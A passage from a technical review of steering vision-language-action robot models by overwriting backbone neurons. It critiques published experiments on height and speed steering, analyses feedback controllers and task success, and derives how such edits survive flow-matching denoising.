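| Extra words in the instruction | weaker effect than steering | weaker effect than steering |
| Six random neurons | minimal difference from no intervention | minimal difference from no intervention |

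Häon and colleagues presented the results for both tasks as box plots, without significance tests. For one speed run, they also plotted the predictions step by step. The effect of the "slow" neurons is hard to see at single steps but clear in the running total of the distance.

The project page presents the results more favorably than the paper does. It describes all four clusters as working, and says the robot does the task "within a higher work space" when the "high" neurons are on and "at a faster speed" when the "fast" neurons are on. A video of a "high" run next to a "low" run would show a difference even if only the "low" neurons had an effect. Steering should be judged against the unsteered robot, and the paper reports little change in that comparison.

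### Why did "high" and "fast" do so little?

Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already "consider" its ordinary motion high and fast, so steering could not increase either. This is possible for height, because a model that always picks the most likely token can settle on one of the three heights in its training demonstrations, and that could have been the highest. Comparing the unsteered arm's motion with the three groups of demonstrations would test this, but they don't report doing so.

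The explanation is less convincing for speed. A slow demonstration lasts longer than a fast one, so it contributes more recorded moments at ten per second. If training sampled those moments evenly, as is usual, the model was trained on more slow motion than fast. One would then expect its ordinary speed to be relatively slow, with room to go faster.

The maximum height may also have been a bad measure. Babu and colleagues point out that an arm may start near its highest position, in which case the maximum is a poor indicator of how high it carries anything. This can't fully explain the results here. All the runs began from nearly the same pose, and the "low" neurons reduced the maximum, so the unsteered arm must have risen above its starting height. The maximum therefore had room to fall, but whether it also had room to rise depends on how high the unsteered arm already went.

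Neurons that promote both "low" and "high" do not explain the asymmetry either, since the "low" cluster has more of them than the "high" cluster and still worked.

A more worrying possibility is that both successes came from damaging the model. "Low" and "slow" both mean less movement. If a strong overwrite just makes the model move less, it would produce low paths and small steps whatever words were on the neurons' lists, and it would never produce high or fast ones. The random cluster was a weak control for this. Six neurons that all promote "low" have value vectors pointing in similar directions, so their pushes add up. Six random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular and mostly don't reinforce each other. If all the vectors had the same length and the neurons sat in one layer, six parallel pushes would add up to 6 units and six perpendicular ones to only about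 2.4. Häon and colleagues also used just one random cluster for the whole evaluation, so nobody knows how much the effects of random clusters vary.

The failed clusters are the better control. The "fast" neurons matched the "slow" ones in number and strength, were mostly in the same late layers and also shared their words, yet they did not slow the predicted motion. The same goes for "high" and "low". If any coordinated push late in the backbone reduced movement, all four clusters should have done so. They did not, which makes it more likely that the "low" and "slow" neurons worked because of what they represent. A stronger test would use several clusters for unrelated words, such as "keyboard", from the same layers and with equally large residual shifts.

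### Steering against prompting

Häon and colleagues conclude that steering may be more effective than changing the prompt. It was for these two models, but the setup put prompting at a disadvantage. All 75 penguin demonstrations had the same instruction, so fine-tuning did not train the model to respond to changes in wording. The seal instructions varied only in the colour of the plate. The added words also made the prompts unnatural, as in "fast risk place seal on blue plate". A fairer comparison would use natural phrasing and a model trained on varied instructions.

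### Whether the robot still did its job

Häon and colleagues report no task success rates, in simulation or on the arm, which makes changes in movement hard to interpret. An arm that swings about without doing its task covers a lot of distance, and one that never lifts the penguin has a low maximum height. Their average of 27.73 percent includes runs at a strength of 20. Babu and colleagues later found that OpenVLA almost never completed its tasks under a speed overwrite that strong.

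Some indirect evidence suggests that the robot could still do the task when the "low" neurons were overwritten. Häon and colleagues plotted ten "low" and ten "high" trajectories from when the robot picked up the penguin to when it released it into the basket. If these are the ten runs of each condition, the robot finished the task every time.

No such evidence exists for the speed measurements, because the robot never carried out the steered actions. Every condition used exactly the same images, so a difference in predicted speed must come from the intervention. But a robot that moved slowly would receive different images from then on, and might speed up again, stop short of the seal or finish the task a little later. The experiment shows that the "slow" neurons made π0-FAST predict smaller steps on a path that the unsteered model had produced, but not that they slowed the robot over a whole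 task. The project page does include a video of a robot with the "slow" neurons on.

### What Häon and colleagues concluded

Häon and colleagues call their results causal evidence that VLAs keep "structured, compositional semantics" after fine-tuning. The experiments reasonably support the causal claim for "low" and "slow" in π0-FAST, since only the activation of six neurons changed. They don't show that the semantics are compositional, which would mean that the models can combine concepts in an orderly way, for instance by moving both low and slow when both clusters are on. None of the experiments turned on a height cluster and a speed cluster together.

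They suggest more cautiously that fine-tuning may make concepts from the earlier vision-language training harder to reach or less connected to behaviour, and they warn that small datasets like theirs may make steering less effective. They did not vary the amount of fine-tuning, so the failure of "high" and "fast" could be specific to these two fine-tuned models. A model trained on more data might respond differently.

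They also acknowledge that all their tasks involved a single arm picking things up and putting them down. They did not try the method on mobile robots, on two-armed robots or in unstructured environments, and they think its stability in those settings still needs testing.

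## What does a fixed overwrite cost in task success, and does feedback help?

Häon and colleagues did not report how often a steered robot completes its task, but Babu and colleagues measured this for OpenVLA in simulation. A fixed overwrite barely lowered the success rate at a strength of 5, but made most attempts fail at 20. They then built CTRL-STEER, which adjusts the strength at every time step. CTRL-STEER keeps the success rate close to the unsteered model's or slightly above it, but it is doubtful that the method steers the arm at all on LIBERO.

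Apart from one test on X-VLA, all their experiments used OpenVLA. They fine-tuned it separately for each of the four LIBERO suites and made 800 attempts per condition, 20 for each of the 40 tasks.

### Can one forward pass control speed?

Babu and colleagues distinguish state-based concepts, such as height, from temporal ones, such as speed. A single image can show the arm's height but not its speed, which is a change in position over time. OpenVLA receives only the current image at each call (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it cannot determine how fast the arm is moving. Babu and colleagues conclude that a neuron associated with speed need not give direct control over speed, and that a controller outside the model should track the motion and adjust the steering strength.

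A single forward pass sets the arm's commanded speed, which is different from measuring its speed. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA outputs a change in the end effector's position and orientation. A larger change per step means a faster arm. Height changes only as these displacements add up over many steps, so if anything, a single pass controls speed more directly than height.

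Buurmeijer and colleagues found some of this information inside the models by training linear predictors on the backbone states of four VLAs, including OpenVLA, using a single forward pass. The predictors recovered the end effector's position with R² between 0.81 and 1.00 (1 is a perfect prediction), but only partly recovered the commanded displacement.

A better reason for feedback is that the right amount of steering changes during a task, and a fixed overwrite can't adjust to this. Babu and colleagues give the example of a robot putting a mug in a microwave. Lifting the mug higher gives it more clearance on the way, but lifting it too high at the door makes it hit the top of the microwave.

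### The PID controller

CTRL-STEER chooses its neurons with a variant of Häon and colleagues' automatic search. For each of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", the search finds the five neurons whose word lists are closest to that word. Babu and colleagues then manually removed neurons with unrelated or conflicting words and kept ten.

The first version sets the strength with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. If c* is the target and c_t the measured height or speed at step t, the error is e_t = c* − c_t, and the strength is

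α_t = K_P·e_t + K_I·(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t) + K_D·(e_t − e_{t−1})

The first term strengthens the intervention as the arm gets further from the target, the second strengthens it if the error persists, and the third responds to how quickly the error is changing. Babu and colleagues used gains of K_P = 4, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1, with a control horizon of 20 steps. They limited the strength to between 0 and 20 because stronger interventions hurt performance. The target was twice the arm's starting height in the height experiments and 30 cm/s in the speed experiments.

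These gains are puzzling for speed. If the controller worked in centimetres per second, an arm moving at 15 cm/s would have an error of 15, and the first term alone would be 60. The strength would then stay at its limit of 20 for most of the episode, much like a fixed overwrite at 20, which nearly always failed. But the PID runs mostly succeeded. In metres per second, the error would be 0.15, the first term would be 0.6, and 20 steps of accumulated error would add only 1.5. The strengths applied for speed may therefore have been very low, but Babu and colleagues do not report them.

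The controller also sends the same number to all ten neurons, although the search words include opposites such as "up" and "down". It isn't obvious why strengthening both together would raise the arm.

### The learned controller

The second version can set each neuron separately. It is a small policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step its input is

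s_t = [a_t, a_t − a_{t−1}, α_{t−1}, t/T]

Here a_t holds the activations of the ten neurons, α_{t−1} holds the previous strengths, and t/T is the fraction of the episode that has passed, with T = 920 steps. The policy outputs ten new strengths. It does not receive the arm's height or speed as input, so it can respond to them only to the extent that the activations reflect them.

Height and speed enter through the training reward:

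r_t = r_steer(t) + λ·r_task

For height steering, r_steer is the current height and r_task signals task completion. Babu and colleagues tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000. If heights are in metres, holding the arm 2 cm higher for 200 steps adds only 4 to the total reward, while completing the task adds at least 100.

Babu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, starting from the PID controller's strengths. With random starting strengths in the speed experiments, success averaged 71 percent across the four suites, about the same as without steering.

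Neither controller slows the model down much. An OpenVLA step took 0.187 seconds without steering, 0.202 with PID and 0.209 with the learned controller.

### Success rates

These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| Condition | Height experiments | Speed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.37% | 71.37% |
| Fixed strength 5 | 70.75% | 71.6% |
| Fixed strength 10 | 71.25% | 57.9% |
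| Fixed strength 20 | 27.37% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71% | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 76.12% |

Strong overwrites clearly reduce task success, though the size of the drop varies by task. At strength 20 in the height experiments, 41 percent of attempts still succeeded in LIBERO-Goal, but only 10 percent did in LIBERO-Long, where the robot has more opportunities to fail.

The difference between the two columns is odd. A fixed overwrite has no target, so strength 20 should have had the same effect in both experiments if they used the same neurons. Babu and colleagues describe only one set of ten neurons, for motion in general, but perhaps they used separate clusters for height and speed in the fixed condition, as Häon and colleagues did. If so, the fixed condition and CTRL-STEER differ in which neurons they use as well as in how they set the strength.

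The learned controller's gains are small. If the attempts are independent, the 2.5-percentage-point gain in the height experiments could easily be due to chance, and the 4.75-point gain in the speed experiments would arise by chance about one time in 30.

Even if the gains are real, they may not come from steering height or speed. Babu and colleagues trained each policy partly on success at the task it would perform, so it could learn any activation pattern that helped. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* steers a VLA directly toward task success, using examples of successful and failed attempts and no motion concept.

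A simpler form of tuning worked about as well. Babu and colleagues picked the best fixed strength for each task, and these choices average 75.6 percent success in the height experiments and 72.75 percent in the speed experiments. Picking the best of several conditions after seeing the results inflates such figures, but they show that a fixed overwrite does not have to lower task success much.

### Did the arm move higher or faster?

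Babu and colleagues write that CTRL-STEER preserves success "while maintaining the desired steering behavior". Their averages for LIBERO give little support to the second half of this claim:

| Suite | Measure | Unsteered | Fixed strength 20 | PID | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Height (m) | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Goal | Height (m) | 1.056 | 1.041 | 1.058 | 1.062 |
| Object | Height (m) | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.211 |
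| Spatial | Height (m) | 1.068 | 1.058 | 1.068 | 1.072 |
| Long | Speed (cm/s) | 11.3 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Goal | Speed (cm/s) | 14.0 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Object | Speed (cm/s) | 14.2 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Spatial | Speed (cm/s) | 17.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Under both controllers, the average speed in every suite stayed within 4 percent of the unsteered speed, far from the target of 30 cm/s. In each of the 40 tasks, the mean height under either controller was within 2 cm of the unsteered height.

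Babu and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot putting a book in a caddy, and describe the arm as higher under closed-loop steering than without steering. But the arm's mean height over all runs of that task was 1.16 metres in both cases. They also use a microwave task as an illustration, and its success rate was 50 percent both with the learned controller and without steering.

They explain that the controller reduces the steering strength when steering conflicts with the task. A good controller should do this near the microwave door. But if the controller changes almost nothing, a high success rate doesn't show that it works, since the unsteered model also has a high success rate.

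At strength 20, the mean height fell in every suite. The overwrite may have pushed the arm down, but the drop could also reflect which tasks succeeded, because the averages appear to include only successful attempts. Weighting each task's result by its number of successes gives exactly the published unsteered speed for LIBERO-Long, 11.255 cm/s. Typical heights in that suite range from 0.55 to 1.16 metres across tasks, so if the few remaining successes came mostly from tasks where the arm stays low, the average would fall even if the arm moved no lower on any task.

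The problem is worse for speed. At strength 20, only 15 of 800 attempts succeeded, including two in LIBERO-Spatial, so those averages mean very little. Babu and colleagues also report how far the arm's speed exceeded 20 cm/s, to leave out slow phases such as grasping. This figure rose in all four suites at strength 20, but their formula takes the maximum excess, so a single jerk can raise it.

### Area above threshold

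Mean height drops whenever the arm reaches down to grasp something, even if it carries the object high afterwards. Babu and colleagues therefore added a measure called area above threshold (AAT). They set a threshold h_th halfway between the lowest and highest heights the arm can reach, and add up the height above it over the episode. They define it in words, which probably amount to

AAT = Σ max(h_t − h_th, 0), summed over all time steps t

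AAT is a sum over steps, so it grows with the length of the episode. Suppose an arm stays 10 cm above the threshold. If it finishes its task in 150 steps, its AAT is 15. If it fails and stays there until the time limit at step 900, its AAT is 90, even though the arm was never any higher. Babu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of the definition. Dividing by the number of steps would remove the problem.

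Failed attempts probably did not inflate the published LIBERO figures, because the AAT averages also appear to count only successes. For unsteered LIBERO-Long, weighting the ten tasks by their number of successes again gives the published value of 181.655, while an unweighted average gives 191.1.

But slow successes can have the same effect. In one LIBERO-Spatial task, where the robot picks up a bowl next to a plate, the best fixed overwrite raised AAT from 78 to 183 while the mean height rose by only 1 cm. The standard deviation of AAT rose from 7 to 210, so a few very long episodes probably account for most of the increase. Across the whole suite, strength 20 raised AAT from 90.9 to 127.3 even though the mean height fell, a pattern that an arm hesitating above the table would produce.

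The controllers had no consistent effect on AAT either. With the learned controller, AAT rose from 90.9 to 98.0 in LIBERO-Spatial, fell from 107.8 to 99.8 in LIBERO-Goal and stayed at about 182 in LIBERO-Long.

### BridgeData

The results on BridgeData V2, a dataset of robot manipulation, are more encouraging. Babu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on its pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator for evaluating real-robot models:

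| Condition | Speed (cm/s) | Success (speed) | AAT | Success (height) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 16.9 | 40% | 39.2 | 40% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 25.2 | 14.9% | 48.0 | 12.5% |
| PID | 18.9 | 45.8% | 47.3 | 46% |
| Learned | 21.4 | 48.9% | 48.1 | 47.6% |

Here the arm did speed up, by 12 percent with PID and 26 percent with the learned controller, and success also rose. The fixed overwrite made the arm even faster but cut success by more than half. Babu and colleagues set out to improve this trade-off.

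AAT rose by about a fifth under both controllers, but Babu and colleagues don't report mean height for these tasks, so longer episodes could explain the increase. The speed result is better evidence because lingering would lower the arm's average speed. However, they give no standard deviations for BridgeData and don't explain why the same method made the arm move faster there but not on LIBERO.

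## How does a backbone edit reach the action expert, and why does denoising not erase it?

In π0, a backbone edit can affect the robot's actions only through the key-value cache, because the action expert takes nothing else from the backbone. The model fills the cache once per action chunk, so an edit that changes the cache is present at all ten denoising steps. But some edits never change the cache, and neurons chosen by their word lists may no longer represent those words in a flow-matching backbone.

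### From a feed-forward layer to the cache

The order of operations inside a layer determines which edits the expert can receive. In openpi, each backbone layer normalises the incoming residual vector and computes its keys and values before the feed-forward step, so the keys and values layer ℓ caches depend on the feed-forward steps of earlier layers but not on its own. Overwriting a neuron in layer ℓ therefore first changes the cache at layer ℓ + 1.

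Each of the expert's 18 layers attends to the backbone layer at the same depth, so an edit in backbone layer ℓ can reach the last 18 − ℓ layers of the expert:

| Edited backbone layer | Expert layers that can receive the edit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 18 |
| 9 | 10 to 18 |
| 15 | 16 to 18 |
| 16 | 17 and 18 |
| 17 | 18 |
| 18 | none |

Overwriting neurons in layer 18, even all 16,384 of them, does not change the robot's actions, because it affects only the backbone's final output vectors, which π0 does not use. The sampling function in openpi runs the backbone on the images and the instruction, keeps the cache and discards the output.

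The same should be true of other models with this layout. OpenTau, an independent VLA code library, implements π0.6 with a 34-layer backbone and an expert of the same depth. If its expert also attends layer by layer, feed-forward edits in layer 34 have no effect.

### How much of an edit the cache can carry

For each token, a layer's cached key and attention value together hold 512 numbers, computed from the 2,048 numbers in the residual vector. At least 1,536 independent directions of the residual stream therefore cannot affect a given layer's cache. If an edit in an early layer points along one of these directions, later backbone layers may still turn it into something that affects the cache further up. An edit in layer 17 can reach the action expert only through the keys and values of layer 18. If its value vector pointed in a random direction, about half its length would lie in directions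 that affect those keys and values. Nobody has reported whether the fraction is higher for the "slow" or "high" directions.

The normalisation before attention divides the residual vector by its size, so the effect of an edit depends on how large it is relative to that vector. Adding a vector of length 10 to one of length 100 has far more effect than adding it to one of length 1,000. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that their edits had weaker effects in later layers partly because the residual stream grows through the layers.

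Normalisation also makes very strong edits harmful. As the strength α grows, every token's normalised vector approaches the same direction, and the part that describes the scene shrinks towards zero. Past some point, a higher α no longer signals "slower" to the expert and only removes information about objects such as the cup and the table from the cache.

Once the edit is in the cache, it can act through the attention values or through the keys. An attention head in the expert outputs

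o = Σ p_j·u_j, summed over all tokens j

where u_j is the attention value of token j and p_j is its weight, which depends exponentially on how well its key matches the query. Suppose the weights stay the same and the edit shifts the attention values of all backbone tokens by about the same vector Δu. The output then shifts by P·Δu, where P is the share of attention that goes to backbone tokens. The rest goes to the expert's own 51 tokens, one for the joint angles and 50 for the actions. A head that gives 80 percent of its attention to the backbone receives 80 percent of the shift, and a head that gives it 5 percent barely responds.

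Changes to the keys have less predictable effects because they alter the attention weights. They could move attention from one object to another, or from the images to the expert's own tokens.

### The second route in π0-FAST

π0-FAST uses a key-value cache too, as the documentation of LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, explains. An edit at the image and instruction tokens can therefore reach its output through attention, as in π0. But π0-FAST's backbone also predicts the action tokens, so the overwrite acts at those positions as well. There, the neuron's contribution goes into the same residual vector that the vocabulary head converts into scores.

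Through this second route, even a neuron in the last layer of π0-FAST can directly raise the score of an action token. Neuron 234025, which promotes four action tokens along with "slow", could affect the arm this way without any later layer responding to the word. π0 has no such route, because its action tokens go through the expert's feed-forward layers, not the backbone's.

Häon and colleagues did not separate the two routes, so it is unclear how much of their result depended on the route that π0 lacks. They could have tested this by overwriting the neurons only at the image and instruction tokens. If overwriting the "slow" cluster there still reduced the predicted speed, attention alone would be enough to produce the effect, at least in π0-FAST.

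### Where the 2025 neurons were

Dividing a neuron's index by 16,384, rounding down and adding one gives its layer. These are the layers for all 24 neurons in the robot experiments:

| Cluster | Layers of its six neurons |
|---|---|
| Low | 1, 15, 16, 16, 16, 17 |
| High | 16, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 |
| Slow | 5, 7, 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| Fast | 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17 |

None of them is in layer 18. The highest index in the clusters is 275,165, while layer 18 starts at 278,528.

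This assumes that Häon and colleagues numbered the neurons layer by layer, which they do not explicitly say for the robot model. But for OpenVLA, they describe the first 176,128 value vectors as the early half of the network, which is exactly 16 layers of 11,008 vectors. The π0 code in openpi also stores each kind of weight in one array with the layer as its first dimension, so flattening it would produce the same order.

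If neurons in the same positions had the same function in π0, edits to all 24 could reach the expert, but most could affect it through only a few layers. Edits to five of the six "high" neurons would reach it through a single layer. In π0-FAST, later backbone layers probably turn the words into motion, but these five edits would not get that processing in π0. A layer-17 edit in π0 goes directly into the keys and values of layer 18, so the expert itself would have to respond to it appropriately.

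The two clusters that worked, "low" and "slow", contain all three early-layer neurons. The "high" cluster, which failed, is the latest of the four in the network. With only four clusters this could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that a word needs several more layers of processing before it becomes motion. Word lists are least reliable in early layers, so the neurons with the best access to the expert are also the hardest to interpret.

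It is probably not a coincidence that none of the selected neurons came from layer 18. If the 21 neurons in layers 15 to 17 had been equally likely to come from any of layers 15 to 18, the probability of finding none in layer 18 would be about 0.2 percent. Häon and colleagues found that action tokens were most common in the last layer, where they may have kept "low" and "fast" out of the top ten tokens. π0 has no action tokens in its vocabulary, so a keyword search on it could select many neurons from layer 18, where they can have no effect. Anyone repeating the search on π0 should leave that layer out.

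### Do the word lists still mean anything in π0?

The neuron numbers from 2025 are for π0-FAST, which Physical Intelligence trained separately from π0. Both models started from PaliGemma, so neuron 234025 began with the same weights in each, but it may or may not still promote "slow" in π0. Repeating the vocabulary projection with π0's value vectors would show whether it does, and this requires only the model's weights.

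The vocabulary head is the more serious problem. According to *π0 fast (PI0Fast)*, the LeRobot library's page on its version of the model, π0-FAST learns by predicting the next token. Every training example therefore goes through the head, and a value vector that promotes the wrong tokens at an action position increases the loss. π0's loss compares predicted velocities with target velocities, without using the head. The model doesn't need the head to run, either. SGLang, a package for serving large models, runs π0.5 without the component that would process vocabulary scores.

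Nothing in π0's action training keeps a value vector aligned with the words it used to promote. In openpi's version of that training, the error signal passes from the action expert back into the backbone and can change the value vectors there. If it changes a "slow" neuron's vector to be more useful for control, the old language head can still produce a list of words for that vector, but the list may no longer describe what the neuron does.

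The head can also change a little, because openpi uses the same table of word vectors to represent the instruction and to score output words. Training can adjust the vectors of words that appear in instructions, since they are inputs to the backbone. These adjustments are made only to improve the actions, so the same vectors may no longer work as well for scoring output words.

Layer 18's neurons are the only ones in the backbone that cannot affect the robot's actions, because π0 discards the output of that layer's feed-forward step. For the same reason, the action loss gives those weights no training signal, so their value vectors should point the same way as in PaliGemma. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, could shorten the vectors but not turn them. These neurons may therefore have the cleanest word lists in the backbone.

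None of this proves that the word patterns have faded elsewhere. They seem to have survived π0-FAST's robot training, and π0 may be similar. π0.5 is probably a better candidate than π0, because with knowledge insulation its backbone learned from predicting tokens and the action expert learned to use the resulting states. Fine-tuning with only the flow-matching loss could weaken that advantage if the loss's gradients reach the backbone.

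A neuron could also be scored without using words. A neuron in layer 17 affects the expert through a short chain of fixed matrices. The first computes the attention values of layer 18, the second writes the result into the expert's residual stream, and the last converts that stream into 32 numbers per action. Multiplying the neuron's value vector through this chain would give an approximate score for each dimension of the robot's motion, much as Geva and colleagues' static score does for each word. The score would need testing because it ignores the normalisations, the effect on the keys and the expert's last feed-forward step, but it would at least measure something that π0 uses.

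### Every denoising step uses the same cache

At each denoising step, the expert in openpi appends the keys and values of its own tokens to the stored ones. The sampler then discards these additions, so the next step starts from the original cache, which still contains the edit.

All ten velocities in the Euler update therefore depend on the edited cache. Denoising removes whatever does not fit the observation, but the edit has changed the observation the expert receives, so denoising does not erase the edit. The expert has no unedited copy of the images for comparison. In π0, it also receives the joint angles directly, so it can still respond to the arm's actual position.

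The overwrite acts again each time the model fills a new cache for the robot's next chunk. The model may use the new images to correct part of the deviation, which can keep the hand from drifting further with every chunk. For example, if the edit lowers the hand by 1 cm per chunk and the model corrects half of any existing deviation, the hand will settle 2 cm below its usual path. If the model corrects 90 percent, the hand will settle about 1.1 cm below.

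### A one-dimensional model

The repeated use of the cache suggests that an edit should persist, but it doesn't show how much of the edit survives in the final action. A case with a single action value can be solved exactly. The derivation below is original to this report and makes assumptions that a real VLA does not satisfy.

Let the noise follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a given observation, let the demonstrated actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If s = 1, the observation leaves the action as uncertain as the noise. If s = 0.1, it nearly determines the action. At time τ, the mixture of noise and action has mean τμ and standard deviation

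σ_τ = √(τ²s² + (1 − τ)²)

A perfectly trained expert predicts the average velocity of all the pairs of noise and action that could have produced the current value x. For normal distributions, this is

v(x, τ) = μ + k_τ·(x − τμ), with k_τ = (τs² − (1 − τ)) / σ_τ²

The first term moves the value towards the mean action. The second term depends on how far x is from τμ, the middle of the distribution at that time.

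Now suppose that an edit to the backbone makes the expert behave as if the mean action were μ + d, and that it does so at every step. Let y = x − τ(μ + d) be the distance from the new middle. Putting the velocity into the Euler update gives

y_{τ+δ} = (1 + δ·k_τ)·y_τ

The shift d no longer appears in this equation, and y equals the noise at τ = 0, so y goes through exactly the same sequence with and without the edit. At τ = 1 the action is μ + d + y instead of μ + y, so the edit moves it by exactly d, however many steps the sampler takes.

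Pushing the noisy action off course once has a different result. If something displaces it by e at time τ and the expert then continues normally, an exact flow turns the displacement into

e·s / √(τ²s² + (1 − τ)²)

With s = 0.1, a displacement at the start shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one halfway through shrinks to a fifth. A displacement at τ = 0.9 keeps about three quarters of its size. Denoising does erase disturbances in this sense, because the expert keeps steering towards the action that fits the observation, and it has more time to correct an early disturbance than a late one. With s = 1, the expert corrects little or nothing because almost any action is plausible.

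An edit might also add a constant bias b to every velocity without changing the mean action that the expert denoises toward. Integrating the displacement formula over τ gives a final shift of about 1.25b for s = 1 and 0.31b for s = 0.1 (about 1.17b and 0.26b with ten Euler steps). A constant bias therefore also changes the final action, but the expert cancels most of it when the observation nearly determines the action (small s).

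The two kinds of edit differ in how they change the velocity over time. Shifting the mean by d changes the velocity by d·(1 − τ·k_τ), which for s = 0.1 is d at the first step and about 5.5d at the tenth. The change has to grow to offset the expert's own pull towards the middle of the path. It will grow if the expert responds to the edited cache as it would to a different observation, such as one from a slow demonstration. It won't if the edit only adds the same small amount to the expert's output at each step.

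### Which denoising steps matter most?

The same equations show how much each step contributes when the edit shifts the mean. Suppose the expert receives the edited cache at some of the ten steps and the original cache at the others. These are the shares of the full shift d that appear in the final action:

| Steps with the edited cache | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | 10% | 0.7% |
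| First five steps | 66% | 6% |
| Last five steps | 34% | 94% |
| Last step only | 1% | 55% |

If the observation nearly determines the action, an edit that vanished after the first denoising step would barely move the final action, by less than 0.01d. The effect's persistence therefore depends on the edit being present near the end of denoising.

An edit affects a choice between two separate actions differently. Suppose the robot can pass a cup on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and the two are equally likely. An edit that makes the expert treat the right side as 90 percent likely at every step sends 90 percent of noise draws to the right. In an exact flow, applying the edit only in the first half sends 77 percent to the right, and applying it only in the second half sends 67 percent. With ten steps, editing only the first raises the share from 50 to about 54 percent, while editing only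 the last changes almost nothing because each draw is already close to one side.

Late denoising steps do most to set the exact value of a nearly determined action, while early steps matter more in choosing between alternatives. Steering toward "slow" or "low" could involve either kind of change. Lowering a path by 2 cm is a small adjustment, but Häon and colleagues' demonstrations came in three distinct heights and three speeds, and selecting one of those is a choice between alternatives. An edit to the cache covers both cases because it is present at every denoising step.

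### Measurements with fewer steps

The most useful evidence comes from attempts to make these models faster. Han and colleagues ran unmodified π0.5 on LIBERO with different numbers of denoising steps:

| Denoising steps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.05% |
| 5 | 98.00% |
| 10 | 98.65% |
| Random number from 1 to 10 | 98.65% |

With one step, the expert receives pure noise and must produce the whole action from the observation. In the one-dimensional model, k_τ is −1 at the start, so a single full step lands exactly on μ regardless of the noise. The 97.05 percent result therefore suggests that the average action is good enough for nearly all of LIBERO, and that the expert has everything it needs to find that action at the first step. An edit to the cache that changes this average would change the action even without further denoising.

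The small drop in success with one denoising step appears to be real. If Han and colleagues ran each variant 50 times on each of the 40 tasks, the one-step variant failed in 59 of 2,000 attempts, compared with 27 for the ten-step variant. The difference between five and ten steps could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues also found that their adaptive method used the most denoising steps when the robot was grasping or placing an object, or when an object had fallen unexpectedly. The velocity changes more during denoising at those moments, so later steps should have more influence. Even with a constant α, an edit could therefore affect denoising differently during transport and grasping.

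In *A1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that denoising can settle on the correct action among several possible ones in fewer than three steps, and that later steps mostly improve precision. This agrees with the two-sided example, where the early steps do more to determine the choice. Their model, A1, combines a vision-language backbone with a flow-matching expert that attends to cached keys and values.

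A1 can also change the conditioning while it works on a chunk. It runs a few denoising steps, such as two, using one backbone layer. It then uses the resulting actions instead of fresh noise as the starting point for the next layer, and stops once the actions barely change. This reduced the time per LIBERO episode from 37.8 to 10.5 seconds while keeping the success rate about the same. The changed starting point does little harm, probably because the final action depends mostly on the current conditioning. In the one-dimensional model with s = 0.1, an exact flow shrinks any difference in the starting value to a tenth.

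But A1 doesn't show what happens when early and late conditioning disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained the expert to produce good actions from any layer, and neighbouring layers usually encode compatible information about the scene. An edited cache, however, would be designed to conflict with the original.

Neither group measured how the cache's influence varies across denoising steps. A direct test would take little compute. The model would process the same images with and without the overwrite, then switch from one cache to the other partway through denoising. The edit should matter much more in the second half of denoising if it shifts a nearly determined action, and in the first half if it selects between routes.

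### What the derivation leaves out

The least certain step in the derivation is the assumption that the edit shifts the mean action by d. The expert learned from caches computed from real images and instructions, and overwriting ten neurons at every token can produce a cache unlike any of them. A small change may work like a slightly different instruction, but a large one may make the expert output an action that is neither slow nor sensible. The edit's effect would still persist through all ten denoising steps.

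The response d may also be zero, if the expert gives almost no attention to the edited tokens or if the edit lies in directions that do not affect the keys and values. Persistence is then irrelevant. The response can vary over the ten steps. The expert has to rely on the backbone when the noisy actions contain little information, but near the end it might attend more to its own partly denoised action chunk. The shift would then be smaller when the nearly determined action is most sensitive to it.

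Attention makes the response nonlinear even when the edit is small enough to look natural. Doubling α may not double the shift, and the same α can have different effects on an empty table and a cluttered one. A real chunk also has 50 actions with several dimensions each. An edit could lower the hand in the first ten actions and leave the rest unchanged, or change the gripper along with the height. The one-dimensional model can't predict which will happen.

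## Has backbone-neuron steering worked in flow-matching models?

Steering through backbone neurons has worked in some tests and failed in others. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 this way as a baseline for their own method. Steering moved the robot clearly towards the intended behaviour in three of six tests and clearly away from it in one. Babu and colleagues tried a fixed overwrite on X-VLA. It did not raise the robot's arm and made the robot fail more often, but they may not have edited the backbone.

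### Neuron steering on π0.5

Two of the six tests measured how high the robot lifted an object while carrying it in LIBERO-Spatial. One required a lift of at most 10 cm, and the other at least 20 cm. Buurmeijer and colleagues ran each method 100 times per test, ten times on each of ten tasks. With value-vector steering, their name for Häon and colleagues' method, about 74 percent of runs stayed under 10 cm in the first test, but none reached 20 cm in the second.

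The 74 percent is a large change from π0.5's usual behaviour. For another baseline, the researchers sampled up to 100 unsteered action chunks whenever the robot needed a new one, and executed a chunk that met the limit if they found one. Fewer than 10 percent of those runs met either limit, so the unsteered robot must nearly always lift objects by 10 to 20 cm.

The results resemble those on the UR5 arm, where the "low" neurons worked and the "high" neurons did almost nothing. But a pass-or-fail limit hides partial effects. If steering raised the lift from 15 to 19 cm, every run would still count as a failure. A run can also meet the upper limit without completing the task, so an arm that moved less for any reason could meet it.

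The other four tests concerned how the robot grasped an object or which object it chose. The wine-bottle test was in simulation, with 100 runs per method, and the others were on a real DROID robot, with 50 runs each. The table shows how often the robot did what was wanted:

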